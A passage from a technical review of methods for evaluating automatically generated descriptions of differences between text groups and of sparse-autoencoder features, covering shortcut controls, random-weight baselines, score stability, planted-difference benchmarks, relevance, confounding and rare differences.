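score with the real description > score of the best rule that ignores it, and

score with a shuffled description ≤ score of that same rule.

Jev meets both conditions on the new passages if the rule to beat is the best single position, since 0.331 is above that rule's 0.015 and 0.013 is below it. The second comparison is too close to mean much, and Jev would narrowly fail it against the middle-token rule, which scores 0.003. An evaluator should allow for sampling error instead of treating 0.013 and 0.003 as different.

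The stored fuzzing runs fail the first condition, so these items can't show whether the descriptions mattered, and better items are needed. The judges may still have used the descriptions. Llama's score didn't change on the corrected marks, which suggests that it was doing something other than reading the marks.

Both controls are necessary because each can miss a shortcut. Testing rules misses any shortcut that nobody has thought of, which a shuffled description can expose. But if the shuffled description is obviously irrelevant, a judge may answer "no" to every item and score exactly at chance, even though it would rely on the marks if the description were plausible. Shuffled descriptions therefore work better when they come from similar groups, such as another pair of airlines, but not so similar that the descriptions are also true of the new groups.

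### Models with random weights

A score can depend on the description and still be weak evidence of what a language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which can't produce sensible text. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and judged the descriptions.

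On the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random versions largely overlapped, while in small models the random versions did relatively worse. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers, so the model had no consistent way to represent any word. Fuzzing scores for that control were near chance. This is also some evidence that the judge did not rely on the marks, because if it had, it would probably have done better than chance here too.

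A random, untrained model can still score well because it usually responds to the same word in the same way. In one such model, a feature was active on the word "papers", and the explainer described it as responding to that word. Such a description can be accurate, and the judge can use it correctly, even if the model has learned nothing about papers.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract things, but it stayed low in random models. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing.

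Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored 0.88 in a detection test with equal numbers of positive and negative items, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

That result is less damaging than it sounds, because the restricted directions were not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction it has learned, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, the part of the autoencoder that determines when a feature is active, also trained freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so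 the test did respond to learning, though not to all of it.

### How much the evaluation settings matter

A shortcut present in every run can inflate scores without making them vary. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the opposite problem of scores that change when the feature stays the same. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Gemini Flash was always the judge. They varied five things separately:

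- **Corpus:** general web text from two collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.
- **Architecture:** three designs of sparse autoencoder.

Besides the three usual scores, they measured *purity*, which is high if the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its description. The table shows the percentage of variance they attributed to each source, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

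| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The paper's main text gives a few different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation in Pythia. Architecture, which researchers usually want to compare, accounts for a small share under either set of figures.

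These shares probably exaggerate the problem for anyone comparing averages. On Pythia, average simulation scores differed by up to 0.15 between architectures and by up to 0.14 between corpora, yet in the table architecture accounts for 2% of the variance and corpus for 38%. This is probably because the researchers could follow the same feature from one corpus to another but not from one architecture to another, since each autoencoder has its own features. The corpus share would then include changes in individual features that cancel out in an average. Some of those changes may also be legitimate, since a feature that responds to legal language has little to respond to in computer code. Still, the choice of corpus moves the average about as much as the choice of architecture, which is a serious problem for comparisons between papers that used different corpora.

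The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If the draws were random and independent for each feature, the averages should be within a few hundredths of each other, and they shouldn't rise and fall together in two unrelated models. A shared random seed that picked texts of the same rank for every feature could have caused this, though the paper doesn't discuss it. If so, much of the variance attributed to draws comes from how the software built the tests, not from ordinary sampling error.

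### Why detection was steadiest

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall. They measure stability with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

For detection, it was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus when the explainer changed, and 0.82 and 0.93 when the wording changed. It was only 0.15 and 0.41 across corpora, and 0.18 and 0.07 across draws. Fuzzing did better across draws, with 0.35 and 0.16. Detection was therefore steady mainly when the texts stayed the same.

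The study didn't test why, but one likely reason is that detection uses only whether a text activates the feature, while simulation and purity also use how strongly. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. For one feature, the explainer wrote the same description in three of the draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, but its detection score was 0.65 each time.

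Detection may also look stable because its scores are coarse. In the paper's printed examples, the scores come in steps of 0.05, and most are 0.60 or 0.65. With so many near-ties, the average barely changes, but small chance differences determine how the features rank.

### Whether rankings can be trusted

Van der Ben and colleagues checked whether the same ten features ranked highest in different draws. Two random picks of ten from the 239 features would share 0.42 features on average. With detection, the overlap on Pythia was about twice that, still less than one feature, and on Apertus it was no better than chance. With simulation, it was no better than chance on either model. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with about two shared features on Pythia.

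Chen, by contrast, did not find that shortcuts reorder features. Jev's ranking of 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its ranking on the new passages, and 0.51 with how well the middle-token rule did on each feature. Chen had decided in advance to conclude that the shortcut harmed the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly larger. This is weak reassurance, because nobody knows whether the test could have detected a real reordering. When Chen planted a position cue, it raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so there was no reordering for the test to detect.

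The two results are compatible because a shared bias and a random error affect rankings differently. Suppose three features deserve scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. A shortcut that adds 0.15 to each makes all three scores wrong but leaves the order intact. If each score instead has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, the first two will swap places about one time in three. Chen tested whether one shortcut changes the order, while van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the order stays the same in a new sample. Their method can't detect a shortcut that is the same in every run.

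Published rankings mostly compare whole dictionaries, not single features, and averaging over hundreds of features removes most of the independent error. Chen checked one such ranking, of two Gemma dictionaries with published median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Correcting the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But in Chen's rerun, the dictionary with the higher published score scored slightly lower even with the original marks, though the difference could be chance. This evidence doesn't show that published rankings are wrong, but a gap of 0.03 from one corpus and one draw is too small to establish which dictionary is better.

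### Controls and repeat runs to report

Chen recommends four checks for tests of features, van der Ben and colleagues recommend a list of settings to report, and Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomized models. For descriptions of text groups, the combined advice comes to the following:

1. Report the best rule that ignores the description, scored on the same samples. For reviews, the evaluator could try length, date and star rating, but should fix the rules before seeing the results or choose among them on separate data.
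2. Report the score of shuffled descriptions with the same judge, and say where they came from.
3. Prepare both groups in the same way. For features, this means cutting passages at random positions and giving negative items the same pattern of marks as positive ones. Simulation scores also need the within-passage part reported separately.
4. If the claim is about what a model has learned, run the whole procedure on a copy with random weights.
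5. Name the corpus, the explainer and its version, the method of choosing samples, and the number of draws.
6. Repeat the evaluation with several independent draws, since this is cheap, and report how much the scores and the ranking change. A general claim also needs a second corpus.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, and a list of top features as unreliable if its overlap between draws is less than twice what chance would produce. The second threshold is too lenient for short lists. With 239 features, lists of ten could pass while sharing fewer than one feature on average, so it is better to report the number they share.

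## Testing the measure where the answer is known

An evaluator who builds a difference into artificial data knows the right description in advance. The evaluator can then check whether a system finds that description and whether the description has a lower error than wrong ones. If its error isn't lower, there is little reason to trust the error measure on real data.

Suppose someone randomly splits 200 reviews of a single airline into two groups of 100 and adds a complaint about legroom to 40 reviews in the first group. If no other review mentions legroom, "mentions lack of legroom" has a V of 0.40 and an error of 0.30. Descriptions unrelated to legroom should have errors near 0.50, because a random split leaves no other systematic difference between the groups. If "complains about the food" also had an error of 0.30, the evaluator should suspect a problem with the judge or with how the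 texts were prepared.

### References that people wrote

Early tests used real data with human references instead of planted differences. For their 54 tasks, Zhong and colleagues (2022) graded each description by its similarity to the human one:

- **A:** mostly the same meaning, such as "is about sports" for "is related to sports".
- **B:** close but different, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports".
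- **C:** correlated but different in meaning, such as "people needs shelter" for "there is an earthquake".
- **D:** unrelated.

In the results described earlier, a grade of A or B counted as a success, and the success rate rose from 7% of tasks to 61% and then 76%. These models are long out of date, but the grading problem the researchers ran into still matters.

The researchers first tried BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are from a language model's representation of their words. Its scores were close together and hard to interpret, so they also graded all 1,350 descriptions by hand. One of the five systems was a control that could only repeat hypotheses from the training data.

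| System | BERTScore | Tasks graded A or B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger GPT-3, fine-tuned, re-ranked | 0.930 | 41 |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, re-ranked | 0.927 | 33 |
| Training hypotheses only, re-ranked | 0.916 | 10 |
| Smaller GPT-3, re-ranked | 0.907 | 17 |
| Smaller GPT-3 | 0.899 | 4 |

The two best systems differ by only 0.003 in BERTScore but by eight tasks in the human grades, where the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.01). The control also has a higher BERTScore than the re-ranked smaller GPT-3, which had more successes. That ordering could be reasonable, since the control got slightly fewer D grades (23 against 27). But the control's phrases may also have raised its score by having the same form as the references, whatever they mean.

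A human reference can also be wrong, as happened with SUBJ, and a good description then gets a low score. Planting a known difference in the data removes most of this risk.

### SYND5

For SYND5, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and Claude write 54,000 texts from instructions such as "Write a rap about a sports team recruiting athletes in French". They combined these into 300 problems, each with two groups of ten texts that differ in two ways. For example, the target group might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, while the comparison group is mostly about art and entirely in French. If the stated goal is to find differences in topic, "is sports-related" is right and "is in English" is a distraction.

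The researchers tested GPT-4 with and without the goal in its instructions. They also tested it with and without a *validator*, a model judge that estimates V for every candidate so that the system can return the one with the highest estimate. Without the validator, the system returned a random candidate. The first row of the table gives the main results, for which Claude decided whether an answer was equivalent to the planted one.

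| Test and scoring | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SYND5, equivalent answers (Claude) | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| SYND5, equivalent answers (GPT-3) | 23% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| SYND5, similar answers also count (Claude) | 53% | 43% | 24% | 24% |
| *New York Times* articles | 55% | 28% | 22% | 16% |

Choosing the candidate with the highest estimated V (the lowest estimated error) roughly tripled the share of correct answers, from 8% to 27% with the goal and from 5% to 15% without it. Re-ranking similarly raised the smaller GPT-3 from four successes to 17 in 2022. If error were unrelated to correctness, choosing by it would have done no better than choosing at random.

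But in some SYND5 problems, the wrong answer has the lowest error. The distracting description, such as "is in English", separates the groups perfectly, so its error is 0. The correct description holds for 60%, 80% or 100% of the target group, and at 60% its error is at least 0.20. A system that only minimizes error will choose the distracting description in such a problem. The difference in language is real, so the measure is working correctly, but it doesn't account for relevance to the goal.

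The last row of the table covers human-written articles that differ in topic and location. GPT-4 recovered about twice as many planted differences in these articles as in the machine-written texts, so the low scores on SYND5 depend on the particular categories, group sizes and texts, rather than on GPT-4 being generally weak or strong on artificial data.

### Deciding whether two descriptions match

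GPT-4's best result on SYND5 is 27% if only equivalent answers count and 53% if similar ones count too. So even when the right answer is known, a judge is still needed, though to compare two descriptions rather than a description and a text.

*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), by Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, reports one of the larger checks of such a judge. The benchmark has 320 pairs of image sets with known differences, such as parked cars versus stopped cars with a driver inside. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores each hypothesis 0 for no match with the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 1 for a perfect match. On more than 1,000 hypotheses, the model gave the same score as a person 80.3% of the time, and their scores differed by 0.104 on average.

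These two figures imply that the model and the person rarely gave opposite scores. If every disagreement had been by half a point, the average difference would have been 0.0985. It would reach 0.104 if only about 1% of the hypotheses got a 0 from one and a 1 from the other. The model is therefore reliable at separating right from wrong, but less so at deciding what is partly right. However, the hypotheses came from an older benchmark of general images, and the result might differ for road scenes.

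The judge must be stricter when measuring best-of-five recovery than when scoring only the top description. If a judge independently accepts 5% of wrong descriptions, a system that submits five wrong descriptions has a 23% chance of being counted as successful.

*HypoBench*, a benchmark by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), breaks the comparison into smaller decisions. Its artificial data have several planted features, such as a student's maths grade and number of publications, and a rule that turns them into an outcome, such as admission. GPT-4o decides which features a system's hypotheses mention, then rates from 0 to 1 how correctly they describe each feature's effect. The score is

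discovery rate = (share of planted features found) × (average correctness for those features).

If a system mentions four of five features and gets ratings of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, its discovery rate is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The rate includes the average rating because a hypothesis can mention the right feature but get its effect backwards, for example by claiming that good maths grades lead to rejection. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which also tests systems on data with hidden causal rules, warns that a score based on matching can be too strict, because it would give no credit to a true claim that isn't the planted one.

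Evaluators can avoid comparing wordings by comparing the texts to which two descriptions apply. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues used 11,979 Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into topics. They labelled articles from the five most common topics 1 and all others 0, so the right hypotheses were the five topics. GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out articles fitted each proposed hypothesis, and the researchers compared these marks with the editors' topics using the *F1 score*:

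F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of accepted articles that belong to the topic, and recall is the share of the topic's articles that the hypothesis accepts. GPT-4o also rated how similar the wordings were, from 0 to 1.

| Planted topic | Proposed hypothesis | Wording | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Simpsons* episodes | "is about episodes of The Simpsons television show" | 1.0 | 0.92 |
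| Atlantic tropical cyclones | "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Roads in the northeastern United States | "is about a New York State Route" | 0.5 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o treated the hurricane hypothesis as a perfect match, although the hypothesis leaves out the Atlantic. Even if the hypothesis matched every article on Atlantic storms, an F1 of 0.52 means that about 65% of the articles it matched were on other topics. The hypothesis about New York roads is worded too narrowly, but it comes closer to picking out the right articles. F1 still depends on how a model classifies each article, but it measures how much a difference in wording changes which articles are selected.

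### Whether low error goes with recovery

Movva and colleagues compared four methods. Their own method, HypotheSAEs, trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts, selects the features that best predict the label, and has GPT-4o describe them. BERTopic groups texts by topic. NLParam trains a small network to predict the label and repeatedly refines descriptions of its units. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and has it revise its hypotheses when they predict badly.

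The table gives averages over three planted datasets, then results on three real ones. The AUCs are for predictions from all of a method's hypotheses together, and R² is the share of the variation in Yelp star ratings that those predictions explain.

| Method | Planted: F1 | Planted: AUC | Headlines: AUC | Yelp: R² | Congress: AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypotheSAEs | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
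| BERTopic | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| NLParam | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

On each of the three planted datasets, ranking the methods by how well they predict (AUC) gives the same order as ranking them by how well they recover what was planted (F1), apart from one tie in F1. This is good support for ranking systems by how well their hypotheses predict.

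This test supports scoring a whole list of hypotheses together, but not scoring each one separately. If the five planted topics are equally common, a perfect description of one topic holds for 20% of the positive articles and none of the negative ones. Its error is 0.40, the same as that of a vague description that holds for 60% of the positive articles and 40% of the negative ones. The error falls to 0 only when all five correct descriptions are scored together.

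The results from *HypoBench* are less clear. The table averages results across four language models from 2024 and early 2025. It uses the benchmark's first version, from April 2025, which the researchers revised in February 2026. Some artificial tasks have three or more possible answers, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared across the two accuracy columns.

| Method | Accuracy, real data | Accuracy, artificial data | Discovery rate |
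| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypotheses without seeing data | 62.9% | 37.1% | 19% |
| Hypotheses from examples | 67.6% | 42.5% | 30% |
| Examples plus iterative refinement | 67.5% | 41.1% | 19% |
| HypoGeniC | 72.8% | 48.9% | 44% |

HypoGeniC is best in every column. Iterative refinement, which rewrites hypotheses to fix wrong predictions, predicts about four points better than hypotheses written without data, but its discovery rate is the same. Its hypotheses mention more of the planted features on average (76% against 63%) but don't describe the features' effects any more correctly. An evaluator who saw only the error rates would have concluded that refinement improved understanding, which the planted answers don't support.

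In a small test on marine data, prediction error and discovery rate ranked two methods in opposite order. The correct hypothesis was that clearer water goes with more hours of sunlight, particularly when there are fewer clouds. Iterative refinement had the lowest prediction error, 0.214, and a discovery rate of 0.5. Hypotheses written without data had an error of 0.306 and a discovery rate of 0.625. Liu and colleagues checked the correctness ratings by hand and concluded that prediction error was the more accurate guide to quality. The test covered only one dataset and one model, so it mostly illustrates how a doubtful match score can make a sound error measure look wrong.

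### Whether rankings carry over to real data

If methods ranked the same on planted and real data, evaluators could do most of their testing on planted data, which takes less effort. In *HypoBench*, methods rank in the same order by accuracy on both kinds of data, though the middle two are nearly tied on the real tasks. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, HypotheSAEs is first on planted data and on two of the three real datasets, but the other methods change order. BERTopic falls from second on planted data to last on headlines and congressional speeches. HypoGeniC is last on planted data but first on Yelp and second on congressional speeches.

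The planted labels explain much of this, because they were topics and BERTopic is designed to find topics. The headline task is to predict which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. Both headlines have the same subject, so knowing the topic hardly helps. Only one of BERTopic's 20 headline hypotheses was significant. HypoGeniC did well on Yelp with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating.

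The setup also favored HypotheSAEs, the winning method. Movva and colleagues adjusted one of its settings so that its descriptions of Wikipedia articles would be about as general as the editors' topics. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to write its hypotheses, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o. HypotheSAEs may well be the best of the four, but a test on planted data whose form suits one method isn't enough to show it.

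Rankings of language models agree less between real and artificial tasks than rankings of methods do. With HypoGeniC, Qwen-2.5-72B had the highest accuracy on *HypoBench*'s real tasks but the lowest discovery rate on the artificial ones. GPT-4o-mini was third on the real tasks and had the highest discovery rate. The discovery rates ranged only from 41% to 46%, so part of the disagreement could be due to chance.

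Another likely cause is that each model made predictions from its own hypotheses. Liu and colleagues had models predict from each other's hypotheses, using a version of HypoGeniC that also draws on published research, and all four predicted best from their own. Qwen scored 78.0% with its own hypotheses and 69.0% with GPT-4o-mini's, while GPT-4o-mini scored 75.3% with its own and 64.7% with Qwen's. The method keeps hypotheses that work well during training, so each model had probably selected those that suited its own way of reading. Which model writes better hypotheses therefore depends on the model making the predictions, which is a strong reason to score all systems with one judge that wrote none of the hypotheses.

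### Recovery without evidence

A system can also name the planted difference without finding it in the data. On *HypoBench*'s easiest college admission and shoe sales tasks, all four models had discovery rates above 50% before seeing any data, because the planted rules were easy to guess. To control for this, Liu and colleagues reversed the admission rules so that, for example, students with an F in maths are admitted. Most models still found the simplest reversed rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% on the more complex ones.

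Truetsch and colleagues also swapped images between the two sets of each pair. At full mixing, half of each set came from the other, so the sets no longer differed. A system that looked at 100 images from each set and answered in one step still named the original difference in 35% of cases. The researchers suggest that it could have recognized two clusters of images within the mixture and guessed that they were meant to be compared. These answers count as successes under the match score, but the error of each description would be about 0.50, which is correct for sets that don't differ. The error measure can therefore be used to detect this mistake in the recovery test. Evaluators should run every planted test on shuffled groups too, and subtract or at least report what systems "recover" from them.

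### How clean the planted difference is

Most planted differences are much larger than the ones people look for in practice. Truetsch and colleagues therefore diluted their image sets by adding the same kind of unrelated images to both. Suppose a fraction *c* of the diluted target set is original. If the right description holds for all of those original images and no others in either set, then V = *c* and the error is (1 − *c*)/2. Recovery stayed stable until *c* fell to about 0.5, an error of 0.25, and then dropped rapidly. All 13 discoveries that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 have a V of 0.21 or less. Images and reviews may behave differently, but a high score on undiluted sets is weak evidence that a system can find differences that small.

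V doesn't fully measure the difficulty either, because dilution and swapping can produce the same V. The one-step system did very poorly on heavily diluted sets and well on heavily mixed ones, partly for the bad reason just described. A planted test should therefore vary both rates, *a* and *b*, not only the gap between them.

The two-step systems in the study could miss very rare differences because they proposed descriptions after looking at only three samples of 20 images from each set. They then ranked the proposals on all the images, but the ranking could not add descriptions that were missing. If 1% of the target images show the difference, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 sampled target images does. Some categories are much rarer than that. In one driving dataset, 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, about one in 19,000.

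Newer benchmarks try to combine a known answer with the complexity of real data. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* uses real scientific datasets whose underlying mechanisms are already known. But a language model may have read about these mechanisms during training. Evaluators can't reverse the answer in real observations the way they can in the admission data, so they have to check which mechanisms the model can name before it sees the observations.

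## What a low error does not show

A description can separate two groups perfectly and still be useless. Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a teacher who wants to know how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones. The description "achieves higher scores" is true of every essay in the first group and none in the second, so its V is 1 and its error is 0, but the teacher learns nothing about style from it.

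A better judge or a larger sample wouldn't help, because the sorting is correct. An error near 0 on real texts is suspicious. The best of the 13 published discoveries has an error of 0.395, so a description with a far lower error may just restate how someone chose the groups.

### Relevance to the question

The 2023 study rated relevance separately. Raters gave a description 2 points if it was directly relevant to the user's goal, 1 if indirectly relevant and 0 if irrelevant. For the essays, "write in first person" gets 2 points. "Use the word 'I'" gets 1, because it hints at a style without quite being one. "Argue for abortion" gets 0, even if it separates the essays better than the other two.

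Three of the researchers used this scale in the blind comparison of GPT-3's descriptions written with and without the goal:

| | Relevant (2) | Indirectly relevant (1) | Irrelevant (0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal given | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| Goal not given | 52% | 16% | 32% |

Giving the system the goal clearly helps, though about one description in eight was still irrelevant. The kappa was 0.56, so other raters might well have reached different percentages. The raters also assumed that every description was true, and nobody had screened the 400 descriptions for V. The share of *valid* descriptions that are relevant could therefore be lower than 79%, since descriptions that restate the groups pass a test of V most easily.

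Rating relevance is hard to delegate, and the best rater is the person who asked the question. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the researchers' ratings, and Anthropic's Claude's had 0.30, compared with an average of 0.71 between researchers. Current models may do better. But the researchers were also guessing, because they had no expertise in most of the fields their problems came from.

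Descriptions that predict well on new texts can still be unhelpful or hard to interpret. Movva and colleagues had three researchers rate 30 descriptions of headlines and congressional speeches, all produced by HypotheSAEs and all statistically significant on held-out texts. By majority vote, 24 were helpful, 29 were interpretable and 23 were both, so about a quarter failed at least one of the two ratings. The next-best method produced only seven descriptions that were significant, helpful and interpretable.

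### Why the groups differ

Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's, but this doesn't show why. Family might matter more to women's happiness. Zhong and colleagues suggest another possibility, which is that women mention people of all kinds more often, including family. (The crowdworkers' stereotypes are a third.)

To illustrate the second explanation with invented numbers, suppose 60% of women's accounts and 40% of men's mention other people, and that in both groups 40% of those accounts mention family. Then 24% of women's accounts and 16% of men's mention family, which gives the published V of 0.08. But "mentions other people" would be the better description, with a V of 0.20, because among accounts that mention people, women and men mention family equally often.

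Random assignment can establish a cause. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) discusses experiments in which economists give information to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then ask everyone open-ended questions. Only chance decides who gets the information. If the informed participants mention politics more often than chance can explain, the information caused the difference. But researchers cannot randomly assign gender, and passengers choose their own airline.

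What the experimenter randomizes also matters. In the headline data that Movva and colleagues used, a website had randomly shown each reader one of two headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks comes from the headlines. But the website had not randomized which headlines mentioned being surprised. Those that did may also have been vaguer or more dramatic, and readers may have clicked for that reason. To isolate the effect of surprise, an editor would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

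### Differences that reverse within subgroups

A difference between two groups can reverse in every subgroup, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. The table shows the invented legroom sample scaled up to 1,000 reviews per airline and split by length of flight, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Reviews that mention a lack of legroom | Subsidiary | Air Canada | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
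| Long flights | 200 of 900 (22%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | −0.08 |
| Short flights | 0 of 100 (0%) | 10 of 900 (1%) | −0.01 |
| All flights | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 0.16 |

Overall, the subsidiary's passengers complain five times as often as Air Canada's, but on flights of the same length they complain less often. Its overall rate is higher only because most of its reviews are about long flights, where passengers of both airlines complain more. If half of each airline's reviews were about long flights, the complaint rates would be 11% for the subsidiary and 16% for Air Canada.

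Both comparisons are correct. The overall V is right for someone who wants to know what the subsidiary's customers write about, but a manager deciding whether to replace the subsidiary's seats needs the figures for flights of the same length.

Similar problems occur in real data. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party. Parks are not a partisan issue, but public land is unevenly spread across the states. To address this, the paper's method lets the researcher name *covariates*, other properties of the texts, such as topic or period, that might distort the comparison.

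Their system builds on HypotheSAEs and changes only the regression that selects the most predictive features, in two alternative ways.

The first method subtracts subgroup averages. In the table, the subsidiary accounts for 90% of the long-flight reviews but only 87% of the long-flight complaints (200 of 230). After the subtraction, flight length alone no longer predicts the airline, and a mention of legroom is slight evidence that a review is not the subsidiary's. The method also gives rare subgroups extra weight so common ones don't dominate the selection.

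This method assumes that the difference has the same direction in every subgroup. Opposite differences in different subgroups are rare in practice, according to earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite, but subtracting averages can't recover them. The second method lets the regression find them by adding a copy of each feature that counts only within one subgroup.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills with planted differences. In the first test, the differences lay within topics that were a quarter as common in one group as in the other. In the second, the topics that distinguished the first group before 2011 distinguished the second group afterwards. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

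| Method | Rare subgroup | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary selection, no covariates | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Subgroup averages subtracted, rare subgroups weighted up | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Separate effects for each subgroup | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Describing 20 texts split at random | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Describing 20 texts chosen using the right answer | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Ordinary selection did no better than describing an arbitrary split. Each new method worked on the problem it was designed for and failed on the other, so a researcher has to know which problem to expect. Adding the covariates to a language model's prompt didn't reliably help.

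Specialists also rated the helpfulness of descriptions of real speeches and maths lessons. Descriptions that only the first new method found averaged 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for those that only ordinary selection found. This is weak evidence, since it covers five descriptions per method and two raters in each field.

An evaluator can apply the same idea to any finished description by reporting *a*, *b* and V for each subgroup. But this works only for recorded covariates, and it still doesn't prove a cause. Estimates from small subgroups are also unreliable. In the original sample of 100 reviews per airline, the 30% for Air Canada's long flights would be three reviews out of ten, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%.

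Some covariates should not be controlled for. If cramped seats lead passengers to give fewer stars, comparing only reviews with the same number of stars would hide part of the difference the seats make.

### Repeated and familiar findings

The 2023 system sometimes returned the same finding twice in different words. For example, one description mentioned the staff's "rude and unprofessional attitude", and another mentioned rude and unhelpful staff. An average of V gives full credit for both.

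Movva and colleagues therefore count how many descriptions on a list remain significant when one regression uses all of them to predict the outcome. A paraphrase of another description adds no new information to the regression, so it doesn't raise the count. HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC predicted the speaker's party from congressional speeches about equally well, but 15 of HypotheSAEs' 20 descriptions were significant, compared with five of HypoGeniC's.

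This count can be too low. If two descriptions hold for almost exactly the same texts, the regression can't separate their effects, and both may be statistically insignificant. A real finding that appears twice would then not be counted at all. The evaluator should merge near-duplicates before running the regression.

A description can also be true and relevant but already known to everyone. Zhong and colleagues rated novelty by asking whether a person could think of the description in five minutes without seeing the data. For negative airline reviews, "contain more negative language" gets 0 points, "complain about the crew members" gets 1, and "mention a language barrier with the crew members" gets 2. Raters agreed less about novelty (a kappa of 0.37) than about relevance, probably because they had to imagine what someone else would think of.

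Where earlier findings exist, an evaluator can test novelty statistically. Movva and colleagues took 300 phrases that a classic study had linked to one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant descriptions from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant when the regression included the phrase counts.

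That shows the descriptions add information, but they need not be new ideas. The old list includes "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, and the corresponding new description is about criticizing oil companies. The new version is clearer and probably predicts better, but a political scientist would be unlikely to call it a discovery. An obvious fact also counts as novel under the test if nobody had put it on the list.

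### Rare differences

Suppose 1% of one airline's reviews mention smoke in the cabin and none of the other's do. The description "mentions smoke in the cabin" then has a V of 0.01 and an error of 0.495, so it would rank below almost any common complaint about food, even though a safety inspector would want to read it first.

In the headline data, headlines that mention photography or images were 26 percentage points more likely than others to win more clicks, the largest gap on HypotheSAEs' list. Yet the description's AUC was only 0.51, an error of 0.49. Mentioning a surprising action or outcome had half the effect, 13 points, but a higher AUC of 0.58. The photography description probably scored lower because few headlines fit it. If winning and losing headlines are equally common, a 26-point gap and an AUC of 0.51 imply that only about 2% do. The gap is more useful than the error rate to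 an editor choosing words for one headline, because the error rate mostly reflects how few headlines mention photography.

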